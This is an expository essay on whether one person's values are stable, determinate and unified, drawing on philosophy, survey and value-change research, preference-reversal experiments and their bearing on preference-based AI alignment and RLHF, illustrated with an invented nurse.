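# Whether an individual person's values form a stable and determinate whole

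## What it would mean for one person's values to be stable, determinate and whole

A person's values are the things that person holds to be worth wanting, protecting or living by, and uses to judge options. Philosophers have long asked whether one person's values form a stable and determinate whole. Plato divided the soul into parts with separate motives. Economists usually assume a single consistent ranking behind a person's choices, and psychologists have spent decades testing that assumption. Designers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the question too. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the dominant approach to making AI systems behave well as fitting them to human preferences. That approach assumes that a person has a settled set of preferences to fit. Disagreement between people or cultures is a separate subject.

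Nora, an invented example, is a 51-year-old ward nurse with two teenage children. Around midnight she opens a video app to watch one clip and is still tapping on new ones at ten to one. Over Sunday lunch she tells her sister that the children come first and that she wants her evenings back. She insists on staying at work until she has properly handed over every patient, so on most days she gets home after the children have eaten. She also has a living will, a document in which a person accepts or refuses medical treatments in advance, in case she can no longer speak for herself. She wrote it at 39, and in it she refused a ventilator in any condition that would leave her dependent on others for daily care. But last Sunday she said she would put up with nearly anything to see the children grown.

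Suppose Nora has an AI assistant that is instructed to serve her values. It picks her videos, manages her shifts and would advise the doctors if she were ever unconscious. Her clicks suggest that she wants more videos, but at lunch she says she wants to close the app at eleven and turn down late shifts. Her conduct on the ward suggests that she wants the late shifts. In her living will she asked for a ventilator to be switched off, though last Sunday she might have wanted it on. Whichever of these the assistant follows, it can cite Nora herself as the authority.

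### Desire, preference and value

Nora's clicks and her Sunday remarks may be evidence of different kinds of things. In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) separated wanting from valuing to explain how people can act intentionally and still be unfree. To want something, in his wide sense, is to have any motive for getting it. To value it is to think it good or worthwhile. Valuing something brings some desire for it, but people can also desire things they don't value. Watson gives the example of a squash player who, during a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face but sees nothing good in doing so. More commonly, a person sees some good in what he desires but desires it more than that good warrants. Nora may think the videos are worthless, or she may think they are a decent rest worth ten minutes and still watch for fifty.

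What a person wants does not show which kind of want it is. Watson compares two men who both abstain from sex. One thinks sex is good but a celibate life is better, so he believes he is giving something up. The other thinks his urges are the devil's work and believes he loses nothing. Evaluative language is also an unreliable sign. Someone brought up to believe that divorce is wicked may go on saying so, and feel guilty at the thought of leaving, even though he himself sees no reason to stay married. So when Nora says "the children come first", she could be expressing a considered judgment or repeating a phrase she learned from her mother.

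Watson defines a person's values as the principles and ends that the person, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", would set out as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. He admits that the articulate life plan this suggests is largely a fiction, and that most people have only some long-term aims and some principles they are willing to defend. He also notes that a desire can influence a person's judgment while it lasts. If Nora sincerely thinks at half past twelve that watching another clip is worth the lost sleep, but thinks so at no other time, it is unclear whether she briefly valued watching it or only seemed to.

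A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the concept thin because it leaves out the reasons for the ranking. The word can also mean several things. If a preference is a disposition to choose, then at midnight Nora prefers watching another clip to sleeping. If it is a matter of liking, she may by then be enjoying neither. If it is a judgment made after considering everything, she prefers sleep.

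Values have more content. Honesty, health and beauty are "thick" concepts, which both describe a thing and commend it. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) adopt the philosopher Charles Taylor's definition of values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend will look for one that is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the quiet bears on something the person cherishes, so only that criterion is a value. Watson's definition concerns a whole life, whereas Klingefjord and colleagues ask people what matters in a particular situation. On their definition, it is unsurprising that Nora uses different criteria at a bedside and at her kitchen table, though how the two sets fit together remains open.

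Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model the move from values to preferences as three steps: evaluate, commensurate, decide. Suppose the ward offers Nora a late shift on Thursday. The shift is good for her patients but bad for her time at home. She has to put these two judgments on a common scale, if she can, before she has a preference to act on. If her children are away on Thursday, her preference may flip with no change in her values. Her preference is also weak evidence of her values, since a colleague might take the same shift for the money.

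### Four properties

A person's values are *stable* if they stay the same over time. A change in preference does not by itself mean that the person's values have changed. A man who stops buying a brand of chocolate after learning how the firm treats its growers may have the same values as before.

*Sameness across elicitations* requires the answers a person gives at roughly one time to agree, however they are elicited. An elicitation is any procedure for finding out what someone wants or values, such as a question, a choice, a price, a rating or an interview. The psychologist Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, divides the requirement into two parts. Description invariance means that rewording the same options doesn't change how the person ranks them, and procedure invariance means that switching to an equivalent method of asking doesn't change the ranking either. Economic theory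 depends on both because it represents a person's preferences by a utility function u, which assigns each option a number so that u(A) > u(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. If Nora picks a concert ticket over a restaurant voucher but demands more money to part with the voucher than with the ticket, her choice implies u(ticket) > u(voucher) and her prices imply the reverse, so no utility function can represent both.

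A person's values have *unity* when they fit together, across motives, roles and moments, into one consistent outlook. They can have unity even when the person lacks the time or means to act on them fully. A father whose two children have school plays on the same evening has to disappoint one of them, but his outlook may still be perfectly unified. Nora's outlook seems less unified, because on the ward she thinks that leaving at six lets people down, and at home she thinks that staying past six does.

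A person's values are *determinate* if, for any two things, there is a fact about whether the person values one more than the other or values them equally, even if no one can find it out. If there is no such fact, the person neither prefers one of the two nor ranks them as equal, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap.

A person can have some of these properties without the others. A man who feels drawn to both the priesthood and marriage, with the same force and for the same reasons at sixty as at twenty, has stable values but is torn between them. If he also leans towards whichever life the latest question brings to mind, and nothing about him settles which he values more, stability is the only one of the four properties he has. A woman who lives wholeheartedly for her business until thirty-five, and then wholeheartedly for a religious order, lacks only stability. At every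 moment there is a fact about which she values more, and her outlook is coherent both before and after the change.

People can answer consistently without having a view. Someone who has never thought about two plans for the town square, but has heard a slogan for one of them, may repeat it whether a survey asks them to choose between the plans, rate them or value them in money, and forget it a few months later. People who do have a clear view can also answer inconsistently. A teenager who knows exactly what he wants may tell his father one thing and his friends another.

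Determinacy and unity are different properties, though they are easy to confuse because a person in conflict often cannot say what matters more. Someone might definitely value career above health, health above leisure, and leisure above career. These values are determinate, since each pair is ranked, but they are not unified, since no consistent outlook could include all three rankings. Values can also be unified without being determinate. A potter may value her friends and her craft within a single outlook, without conflict, but because the two have never competed, nothing in her settles which is worth more to her.

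Watson also distinguishes unity from determinacy. He writes that a person has to judge from some standpoint, but need not have only one, and that the standpoint need not be completely determinate. He is inclined to think, however, that when the split is severe enough, having more than one standpoint amounts to having none. If so, extreme disunity would also rule out determinacy.

### Four positions

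Slovic opens with a story about three baseball umpires that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler used in 1990. One calls the pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. The first two assume there is a fact about each pitch before the call. The corresponding view of values is the *hidden-fact* position, that a person's values already exist and elicitation measures them, usually with error. The third umpire's view corresponds to the *construction* position, that people make their values as they answer. Two further positions, which the story doesn't illustrate, are that a person has several sets of values and none is privileged, and that a person's values are whatever the best interpretation of the person assigns.

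The economist Charles Plott defended a version of the hidden-fact position, the "discovered preference hypothesis", which Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, sets out. Plott held that each individual has coherent preferences, though unfamiliar tasks and biases can keep them from showing. With enough incentive and experience, people arrive at considered choices that reflect the stable preferences underneath. Machine learning often builds in a similar idea with a formula known as Boltzmann rationality:

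P(c) ∝ exp(β · EU(c))

Here P(c) is the probability that a person makes choice c, EU(c) is the expected utility of that choice to the person, and β measures how reliably the person picks what is better. With two options one unit of utility apart, a β of 0 gives a coin toss, a β of 1 gives the better option a 73 per cent chance, and a β of 3 raises this to 95 per cent. Nora's late-night taps would then be noisy readings of a quantity that exists whether she taps or not. An AI would have a definite target and could be right or wrong about it. Its work would be estimation: collect more readings, learn how each kind of evidence errs, and correct for that. (Whether behaviour alone could ever separate a person's aims from a person's errors is a further problem.)

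On the construction position, the assistant cannot stand back in this way. *Knowing What You Want*, a 1988 chapter on measuring changeable values, contrasts the faith that elicitation procedures are "neutral tools" with the possibility that, when people do not know what they want, the procedures shape the values they express. A question can confuse the respondent, hint at a correct answer, or draw out a more extreme and more coherent view than the respondent held. This still allows for a vague view that the question distorts. A more radical constructionist would say that Nora had no ranking of independence against survival until she filled in the form at thirty-nine, so the form had nothing to distort. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more moderate and hold that people construct preferences from their values and reasons. An AI could then track those values and reasons. But if values also arise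 when people are asked about them, the AI's own wording, menus and timing would be among the causes of what it was trying to track, and it would need a standard for asking well rather than for measuring accurately.

The view that a person has several sets of values, none of them privileged, starts from cases like Nora's midnight. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more chips, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl. Their model gives each user an impulsive self, which continues whenever the current item appeals to it, and a forward-looking self, which decides whether to leave only when the item does not appeal to the impulsive self. A platform that observes only how long the user stays cannot tell whether a longer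 visit served the forward-looking self or overrode it. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one might say the person has two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat the forward-looking self's preferences as the actual ones. Someone who holds that no set is privileged would not make that choice.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in letters that Sugden prints, gave a reason for making it. People often feel that some of their choices better express their "true self", typically those they make when they are calm and have time to reflect. Sugden doubted that people sort their choices this way as often or as consistently as Kahneman supposed, and thought the idea of a true self was itself problematic. Without a true self, an AI would have to keep several profiles of Nora (the midnight viewer, the nurse, the mother at lunch, the author of the living will) and a rule for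 which of them applies when, and that rule could not come from any one profile without favouring it.

On the interpretation position, Nora's values are whatever assignment of values makes the best sense of everything she does, says, feels and regrets, with no further fact behind it. Each act that an assignment has to treat as a mistake counts against it. If several assignments tie for best, Nora values A more than B if all of them rank A above B, and if they disagree there is no fact about which she values more. An AI working on this position might gather the same evidence as one working on the hidden-fact position and compare assignments in much the same way, but the two would treat ties differently. On the hidden-fact position, a tie is ignorance that more evidence might cure, and the AI should report how probable each answer is. On the interpretation position, a tie that survives all the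 evidence is a gap in Nora's values, and a probability would misdescribe it.

Like the interpreters, Kahneman thought a person's values can have gaps. He believed that for some choices even the true self has no answer, and that people who see their own conflicting replies side by side are dumbfounded. An assistant at a hospital bedside still has to recommend something, because the ventilator is either on or off. If one reading of Nora is that she valued independence above survival all along, another is that she changed her mind once the children were older, and neither reading is better, then whatever the assistant advises will rest on something besides her values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that when a person's preferences are incomplete or conflict over time, the system should follow standards for what a good assistant does in such a situation.

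## Stability: how much a person's values change over days and years

Nora's living will and her remark last Sunday, made twelve years apart, conflict on whether she would want a ventilator. She may have changed her mind for good. She may have filled in the form after a terrible week on the ward, in a mood that passed within days. Or her view may never have changed, and she took "dependent on others for daily care" to mean something worse than the doctors would.

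### Three causes of a changed answer

A person's answers about their values can differ over time because of lasting change, passing fluctuation or measurement error. In a fluctuation, the person really does see things differently for a while and then drifts back. Measurement error is anything that makes the answer differ from what the person thinks at that moment, such as a vague question or a slip of the finger.

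Errors in reporting a view are easy to confuse with changes in the view itself. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a person gives her usual answer with probability p each time she is asked. Her answers on two occasions match if both are the usual one or both are the unusual one. Her retest agreement, the share of questions she answers the same way when asked again later, is therefore p² + (1 − p)². With p = 0.9, this is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82 per cent. Someone who never changes her view but misreports it one time in ten will seem to have changed her mind on nearly one question in five.

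Agreement would also be 82 per cent if moods turned people against their usual answer on one day in ten, or if everyone reported their views perfectly and 18 per cent had really changed sides. A third interview helps to identify real change. If answers vary around a fixed view, the first and third interviews still agree 82 per cent of the time, but if 18 per cent of people really change sides in each interval, agreement falls to about 70 per cent (0.82² + 0.18²). To separate error from mood, a researcher can ask the question again within minutes, though people may then repeat the answer they remember.

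### Schwartz's values over months and years

Most of the long-run evidence uses a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which arranges ten broad values, including security, achievement, benevolence and self-direction, in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to motivate the same actions, and opposite values tend to conflict. For example, an employee whose boss asks for something objectionable can act on conformity by complying or on self-direction by refusing, but not both.

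*The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues) cites earlier work in which people with no particular upheaval in their lives took values questionnaires twice. Their scores correlated at about .90 over a month and .60 over two years, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same place relative to everyone else. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) reports on 1,599 Dutch people surveyed in seven waves between 2008 and 2020. Scores from neighbouring waves, one to three years apart, correlated at .53 on average, and scores from the first and last waves correlated at .44.

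The Dutch correlation of .44 over twelve years is surprisingly high. If the correlation between neighbouring waves (.53) fell short of 1 only because of lasting change in random directions, six such steps would leave a correlation of about .02. Much of the shortfall must therefore be measurement error or temporary fluctuation. If all of it is, the correlation for the underlying values over twelve years is about .83 (.44/.53). That is an upper estimate, because some lasting change presumably happens between neighbouring waves too. The correlation of .90 over a month also suggests much less error than this estimate assumes. The questionnaires may have differed in quality, or people may have remembered their answers after four weeks.

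A correlation between people can also miss change altogether. If three nurses rate the importance of security at 2, 3 and 4 when they are twenty-five, and at 4, 5 and 6 when they are fifty, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though all three have changed. Leijen and colleagues therefore also compared each person's ordering of nine values in 2008 with the same person's ordering in 2020. The median correlation was .70, but individual correlations ranged from −.97, an almost reversed ordering, to 1. The median was .51 for the youngest generation and .72 for the baby-boomers. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, which uses two long-running German panels, similarly reports that the wave-to-wave correlation for values such as tradition and security rose, with a dip, from .46 to .72 as people went from their early twenties to their forties. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental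 Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, found among 2,875 Australians that the more important a value was to a person, the more stable it tended to be over two years.

Across four studies, Bardi and colleagues found that a rise in a person's score for one value went with slight rises in its neighbours on the circle and falls in its opposites. Random errors in people's answers would not produce this pattern, but a passing mood might, since a frightening month could raise security and conformity together. They mention a likely example, in which comparisons of different groups of people found security rated higher after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and later back at its old level. In their own studies, people who had gone through more life-changing events showed more value change, and age made only a marginal difference once those events were taken into account.

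How much a given event changes people is harder to say. Pop and David (2026), in *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, pooled 35 studies of war, migration, education, economic upheaval and other events, and found a small average effect of .33 standard deviations. The studies varied so much that they themselves consider a single overall figure unsafe. They also included studies in which nothing happened except that time passed, and there the effects ran from .28 to .46, against .23 to .32 for education. A student whose values shift at university might have shifted as much in a job. (Values that change because of a choice the person made, such as having a child, raise further problems.)

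Studying much shorter intervals requires a different method. In *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, a phone app prompted people seven times a day for a week to report what they had just been doing and how important each of nine values had been to them during it. These answers can vary from hour to hour without any change in what the person values. Nora might rate helping others highly during a drug round and hardly at all while watching videos, because the two activities involve different things she cares about. Wagner and Gander (2024), in *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being*, ran a two-week diary study with 199 people on character strengths, which are closely related to values. They treated day-to-day variation as part of how a lasting trait is expressed, and found that general trait scores and daily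 reports converged well. On this view, a value is more like a person's average over many days than a fixed level that should appear every day.

### Converse and people without opinions

Some people who change their answer to a political question may never have held a view on it. Converse (1964), in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, studied a panel of Americans who answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many switched sides, but nearly as many switched in one direction as in the other, and answers correlated about as well over four years as over two. If people had really been changing their minds, the changes should have accumulated and made the four-year correlation weaker. For one question, the data fitted a model in which some people held a firm view and never changed it, while everyone else picked a side at random each time. Random answers from people who hold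 no view on the question are called non-attitudes.

In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, Achen (1975) built a model of how people answer surveys that allows for vague wording and vague answer categories. When he applied it to the principal earlier study, nearly all the inconsistency in the answers came from the questions rather than the respondents. On his account, people had opinions, but the survey measured them badly.

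The two accounts are very hard to tell apart. If 64 per cent of a population hold firm views and 36 per cent toss a coin each time, retest agreement is 82 per cent. It is also 82 per cent if everyone has a view and reports it correctly nine times in ten. If the two sides are equally popular, the populations also match exactly over three interviews, the number in Converse's panel, with 73 per cent of people giving the same answer every time. With a fourth interview, the figures would differ slightly, at 68.5 per cent for the first population and 65.6 per cent for the second.

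Evidence from outside the panel counts somewhat against the view that flawed questions explain all the instability in people's answers. Answers to a single question about party identification can be as stable as scores on a scale that combines 25 items, and it is not obvious why that question would be less prone to error than others. Some people probably have firmer views on some subjects than on others. But if a respondent guessed or misunderstood the question, a changed answer is not evidence of a changed value. A non-attitude is the lack of a determinate view, and it can last for decades.

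### Who should get the kidney?

Repeating a question within days leaves less time for people's lives to change. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two invented patients should receive the only available kidney. Researchers have proposed training AI systems on the public's answers to such questions, which are usually collected only once. In the larger of two studies, 52 people completed at least half of ten sessions over two weeks, with six pairs of patients repeated throughout. People gave their own usual answer 99 per cent of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on controversial pairs.

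Carelessness does not explain this switching well. People could confirm each choice or go back, and they went back less than 2 per cent of the time. They also took longer when their answer differed from their usual one. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as waiting time and years of life gained, and found that people switched more often when those weights made the two patients nearly equal.

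Boerstler and colleagues then fitted a separate statistical model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 per cent of all possible pairs, only slightly more than the 73 to 75 per cent for models of different people. Models fitted to a simulated chooser who applied a fixed list of rules without error agreed on only 88 per cent, so more than half of the apparent instability came from fitting models to limited data. They take the remaining gap as evidence that people changed how they decided, but they did not simulate a chooser with fixed rules and occasional errors, whose models would also have agreed less than 88 per cent of the time.

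Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Moral Change or Noise?*, presented at a leading AI conference in 2026. Of 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three valid sessions, and 132 of those completed all five. The sessions were about 45 hours apart on average. Each contained 60 pairs of patients described by eight features, including dependants, past violent crimes, drinking and the chance of rejecting the organ. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features reshuffled. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In two more, two features favoured each patient and the rest were equal. In the hardest, four features favoured each patient.

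Depending on the pair of patients, people departed from their own usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often when there were more trade-offs. The 20 per cent figure is larger than it looks, because someone who departs from her usual answer that often will contradict herself on 32 per cent of retests. Even someone tossing a coin would depart from her usual answer only 34 to 38 per cent of the time, depending on how many sessions she completed, because "usual" means whichever patient she chose more often.

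To see whether people's way of deciding had changed, Keswani and colleagues also fitted a model to each session and let pairs of models choose on 10,000 random comparisons. They corrected the agreement for chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that agree on 80 per cent of pairs, where chance would give 50 per cent, score 0.6. Scores fell as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12). If people's principles changed over these two weeks, most did not change much.

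Instability also made people harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on both measures, which put 147 people in a group with stable answers and stable models and 153 in a group with neither. Error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group, depending on the type of AI model. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because even a model that always predicted a person's usual choice would be wrong one time in ten if she departed from it one time in ten.

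### Learning or noise

High prediction error alone is weak evidence that a person's values changed, because someone with fixed values and noisy answers is also hard to predict. Error that rises over time is better evidence. For the unstable group, models trained on the first, third or fourth session became less accurate when tested on later answers, as they would if values had changed lastingly. The trend for models trained on the second session fell just short of significance. Growing boredom could also produce this pattern by making later answers noisier. Comparing how well a model predicts held-out answers from its own session, early and late in the study, would help to distinguish boredom from lasting change.

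Keswani and colleagues argue that the changed answers are not just random noise, since they were more common on difficult pairs and among people who weighed more features. But the link with difficulty doesn't show this, because the Boltzmann formula, which treats choices as noisy readings of fixed values, also predicts more changes on difficult pairs. With β at 1, it predicts that a person will give the same answer on a retest 61 per cent of the time if they value the two patients one unit apart, and 91 per cent of the time if the gap is three units. Boerstler and colleagues add that a person may be indifferent between two closely matched patients and choose either, without any change in strategy.

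People whose answers were stable came to rely on fewer features over the sessions, and Keswani and colleagues see two possible reasons. People may tire and fall back on whatever is easiest to compare, or they may start with a muddle of considerations and work out, by making choices, which ones they think matter. Suppose a participant holds patients' past crimes against them at first but ignores the crimes by the fourth session. She may have decided that a hospital shouldn't punish anyone, or she may have stopped reading that line, and her choices could be identical in both cases.

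Seeing more of her choices would settle part of this. If she went back to counting crimes after a week's rest, tiredness would be the better explanation. If she went on ignoring them, the change would have lasted, but lazy shortcuts and moral convictions can both last. The change is learning only if she had, or came to see, some reason for it, and a record of which patient she picked does not contain her reasons. Keswani and colleagues reach much the same conclusion and call for methods that collect people's reasons as well as their choices.

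The reasons people give are imperfect evidence too. The people who finished all five sessions ranked the features by importance and described their strategies, but their reports did not always match the weights their choices implied. Still, an explanation gives others something to check. If Nora can say that she wrote her living will after nursing a man through a miserable year on a ventilator, and that she has since seen several patients go home, her doctors have grounds to treat her new view as considered. They would do well to ask again next month if she can say only that she feels differently now.

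## Preference construction: whether asking reveals a preference or makes one

In the kidney studies, people answered the same question on different days. Other experimenters ask about the same options within about an hour but change the method, for instance from choosing between them to pricing them. People contradict themselves here too, in a direction experimenters can predict, which random slips would not explain.

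### Two bets worth the same

The best-known case involves a pair of bets. The safe bet offers a 99 per cent chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1 per cent chance of losing 1 dollar. The long shot offers a 33 per cent chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67 per cent chance of losing 2 dollars. Their expected values, the average amounts they would pay over many plays, are almost identical:

Safe bet: 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = 3.95 dollars

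Long shot: 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = 3.94 dollars

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, gave 173 students twelve pairs of this kind and reported the results for six that had no bets in common. The students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Choosing the safe bet but asking more for the long shot is a preference reversal, and 127 students did this every time they had chosen a safe bet. The opposite pattern was rare, and 144 students never asked more for the safe bet after choosing the long shot. Indifference is a poor explanation, because students who reversed had rated their preference for the chosen bet as strongly as students who did not.

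The students might still have had one true ranking of each pair and misreported it now and then. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested this idea with a simple model. Let p be the share of cases in which a student truly prefers the safe bet, and suppose that errors occur at one fixed rate in choosing and another in pricing. Let a be the share of cases in which the safe bet wins both the choice and the higher price, d the share in which the long shot wins both, b the share of reversals of the usual kind, and c the share of the opposite kind. Then

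p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The left side can never exceed 0.25, but the right side is about 0.29 for the students' answers. The closest fit, with p at one half, would also require both kinds of reversal to be equally common, but the usual kind was about fourteen times as common as the other. Random error alone therefore cannot explain the reversals. A systematic error still could, if people know which bet they prefer but habitually ask too high a price for long shots.

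### Why prices and choices differ

Lichtenstein and Slovic thought that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, but not far enough. This would barely affect the price of a near-certain 4 dollars, which needs little adjustment, but would lead people to overprice a one-in-three chance of 16 dollars. Choosing between two bets has no such starting point. In a second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, the relative size of the prizes affected only the prices people gave, and the difference in possible losses affected only their choices.

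They then moved the experiment to a casino. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (1972) reports on 44 people, seven of them dealers, who played with their own money on the balcony of the Four Queens in Las Vegas. After a player named a price for a bet, a roulette wheel generated an offer. If the offer was at least as high as the price, the player sold the bet for that amount. Otherwise, the player had to play it. Overcharging doesn't pay under this rule, because a player who thinks a bet is worth 7 chips but asks for 12 will miss an offer of 10 and be left with a bet worth 7.

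The players still reversed their preferences. In 185 of the 229 cases (81 per cent) in which they chose the safe bet, they put a higher price on the long shot. Nobody played for more than 25 cents a chip, but a session took one to four hours and the largest loss was 82.75 dollars. The casino game also included bad bets, which players would pay to avoid. According to the explanation, people pricing a bad long shot start from the large possible loss and so offer too much to escape it. As predicted, in 85 of the 112 cases in which players had chosen the bad long shot over its alternative, they offered more to avoid the long shot than to avoid the alternative. A general taste for high prices, or for playing instead of selling, would have made this result less likely.

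Economists suspected that the psychologists had made a mistake. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, Grether and Plott (1979) listed possible explanations for the reversals that would leave economic theory intact, such as weak incentives, confusion, bargaining habits and students' distrust of psychologists, and designed experiments to rule out as many as they could. Students reversed at least as often when the bets paid real money as when they didn't.

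In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman added a third option, a fixed sum of cash between the prices a person had put on the two bets. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the long shot at 6 dollars and the safe bet at 3.50, and is then offered 5 dollars. If she takes the 5 dollars over the long shot, she overpriced the long shot, judging by that choice. If she prefers the long shot to the cash, the cash to the safe bet and the safe bet to the long shot, her choices are circular. About two-thirds of reversals came solely from overpricing the long shot, and only about one in ten involved circular choices.

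They attributed this to the method of response, since people asked to answer in dollars give more weight to whatever is already in dollars. In a simplified illustration, each bet can be scored from 0 to 1 on its chance of winning (0.99 for the safe bet and 0.33 for the long shot) and on its prize as a fraction of 16 dollars (0.25 and 1). If chance gets a weight of 0.7 and the prize 0.3, the safe bet wins by 0.77 to 0.53. With the weights swapped, the long shot wins by 0.80 to 0.47, and neither set of weights is obviously the person's own.

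Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with a student who had chosen the safe bet over the long shot all three times, but had priced the safe bet at 400 points and the long shot at 550. Lichtenstein explained that he would buy the long shot from her for 550, swap it for the safe bet he preferred, and sell that back to her for 401. He would then own neither bet and be 149 points poorer, and she could repeat the trades. Economists call this cycle a money pump. The student laughed and agreed that his answers didn't fit together, but said he would lower his price for the long shot only "to make myself look rational", because the bet was worth more to him than the lower price. He also said he would not be happier playing it. Of the eleven students interviewed this way, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one after hearing about the money pump, and two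 refused to change anything.

### Arbitrary prices and pre-ticked boxes

If a question can shift the weights that people use, it might also supply a value where they have none. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked students whether they would buy various products for a number of dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then stated the most they would pay. Those whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of about $56 for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth about $16. Nearly everyone still offered more for the keyboard than for a cordless trackball. The students seemed to have a sensible ordering of the products but no fixed idea of their worth in dollars, so an irrelevant number set the general level of their prices and their later answers stayed consistent with it.

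Later results were much weaker. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found small effects or none when they asked people to value ordinary goods and lotteries. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named a price for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Irrelevant numbers probably do influence some valuations, but the threefold difference for the keyboard is a poor estimate of the size of that influence.

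Keyboards and noises also matter little to most people, so a vague price for one is very little evidence of their values. In *Default Options in Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals for End-of-Life Care*, Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) studied a decision with much higher stakes. They gave 132 seriously ill patients real advance directives, documents like Nora's living will. One version had the box for comfort-oriented care already ticked, another had the box for life-extending care ticked, and a third had no boxes ticked. Patients could change any choice. Comfort-oriented care was the choice of 77 per cent of patients when it was pre-ticked, 61 per cent when nothing was, and 43 per cent when life-extending care was.

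Halpern and colleagues suggest that patients may not have deep-seated preferences about such care. Their figures also allow a more cautious reading, in which most patients have a view and a large minority have none, or one too weak to override a pre-ticked box. If pre-ticking an option sometimes leads people to choose it and never leads them to reject it, then about 43 per cent of patients would choose comfort on either pre-ticked form and 23 per cent would choose it on neither. The answers of the remaining third or so would depend on which box was ticked. There were so few patients in each group that the true fraction could easily be quite different.

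Some of that minority may have had a different kind of view. A patient who thinks the ticked box is the hospital's recommendation, and who wants to follow her doctors' advice, gets what she wants whichever box the form has ticked. Another may leave the tick alone because she finds the subject unbearable. The directive records the same answer for both, and a doctor who reads it two years later as a considered refusal of treatment will be wrong about both.

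### Plott's reply

Plott's discovered preference hypothesis holds that reversals occur early, when a task is unfamiliar and people rely on rough rules. If he is right, reversals should fade as people gain experience, and a person's final ranking should not depend on the prices she saw along the way. The second prediction matters because practice could also make a person consistent by teaching her a new preference rather than revealing one she already had.

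The casino results suggest that money alone does not eliminate preference reversals. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that the source of the bias was "cognitive, not motivational". Repetition reduces reversals more than money does. In *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*, Chu and Chu (1990) subjected people to an actual money pump, and reversals dropped sharply within a few rounds. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, found that reversals also declined in repeated auctions.

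The second prediction has less support. In *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (2003), Loomes, Starmer and Sugden found that people's bids tended to move towards the market price of the previous round. Someone who knew what a bet was worth to her would have no reason to do this in an auction that rewarded honest bids. In *Market Experience Eliminates Some Anomalies—and Creates New Ones* (2009), Braga, Humphrey and Starmer reported that experience reduced the usual reversals but produced more of the opposite kind. Market experience can evidently make people less prone to a particular inconsistency, but it is much less clear that it does so by uncovering a preference they already had.

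Sugden notes that Kahneman and Tversky, in their early work on risk, treated departures from standard theory as mistakes that people would normally correct if they could, but that Kahneman later rejected Plott's very similar argument. Plott's hypothesis is also of little use where practice is impossible. Nora can price a hundred bets in an afternoon and learn from the results, but she will find out at most once what it is like to depend on a ventilator.

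### Ratings used to train AI

Developers of language models depend on quick judgments from people who may have had no practice either. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers the second scores highly. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that developers should check whether the ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

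One proposal distinguishes four kinds of response. A non-attitude carries no information about a person's values. A constructed preference carries some, though the person forms it on the spot from whatever considerations stand out. A measurement artifact comes from a misread question or a misused scale. A genuine preference reflects a real attitude, though perhaps one the person has not fully worked out. The proposal is to exclude or discount non-attitudes, interpret constructed preferences with caution, fix the procedure that produced the artifacts, and train without reservation only on genuine preferences.

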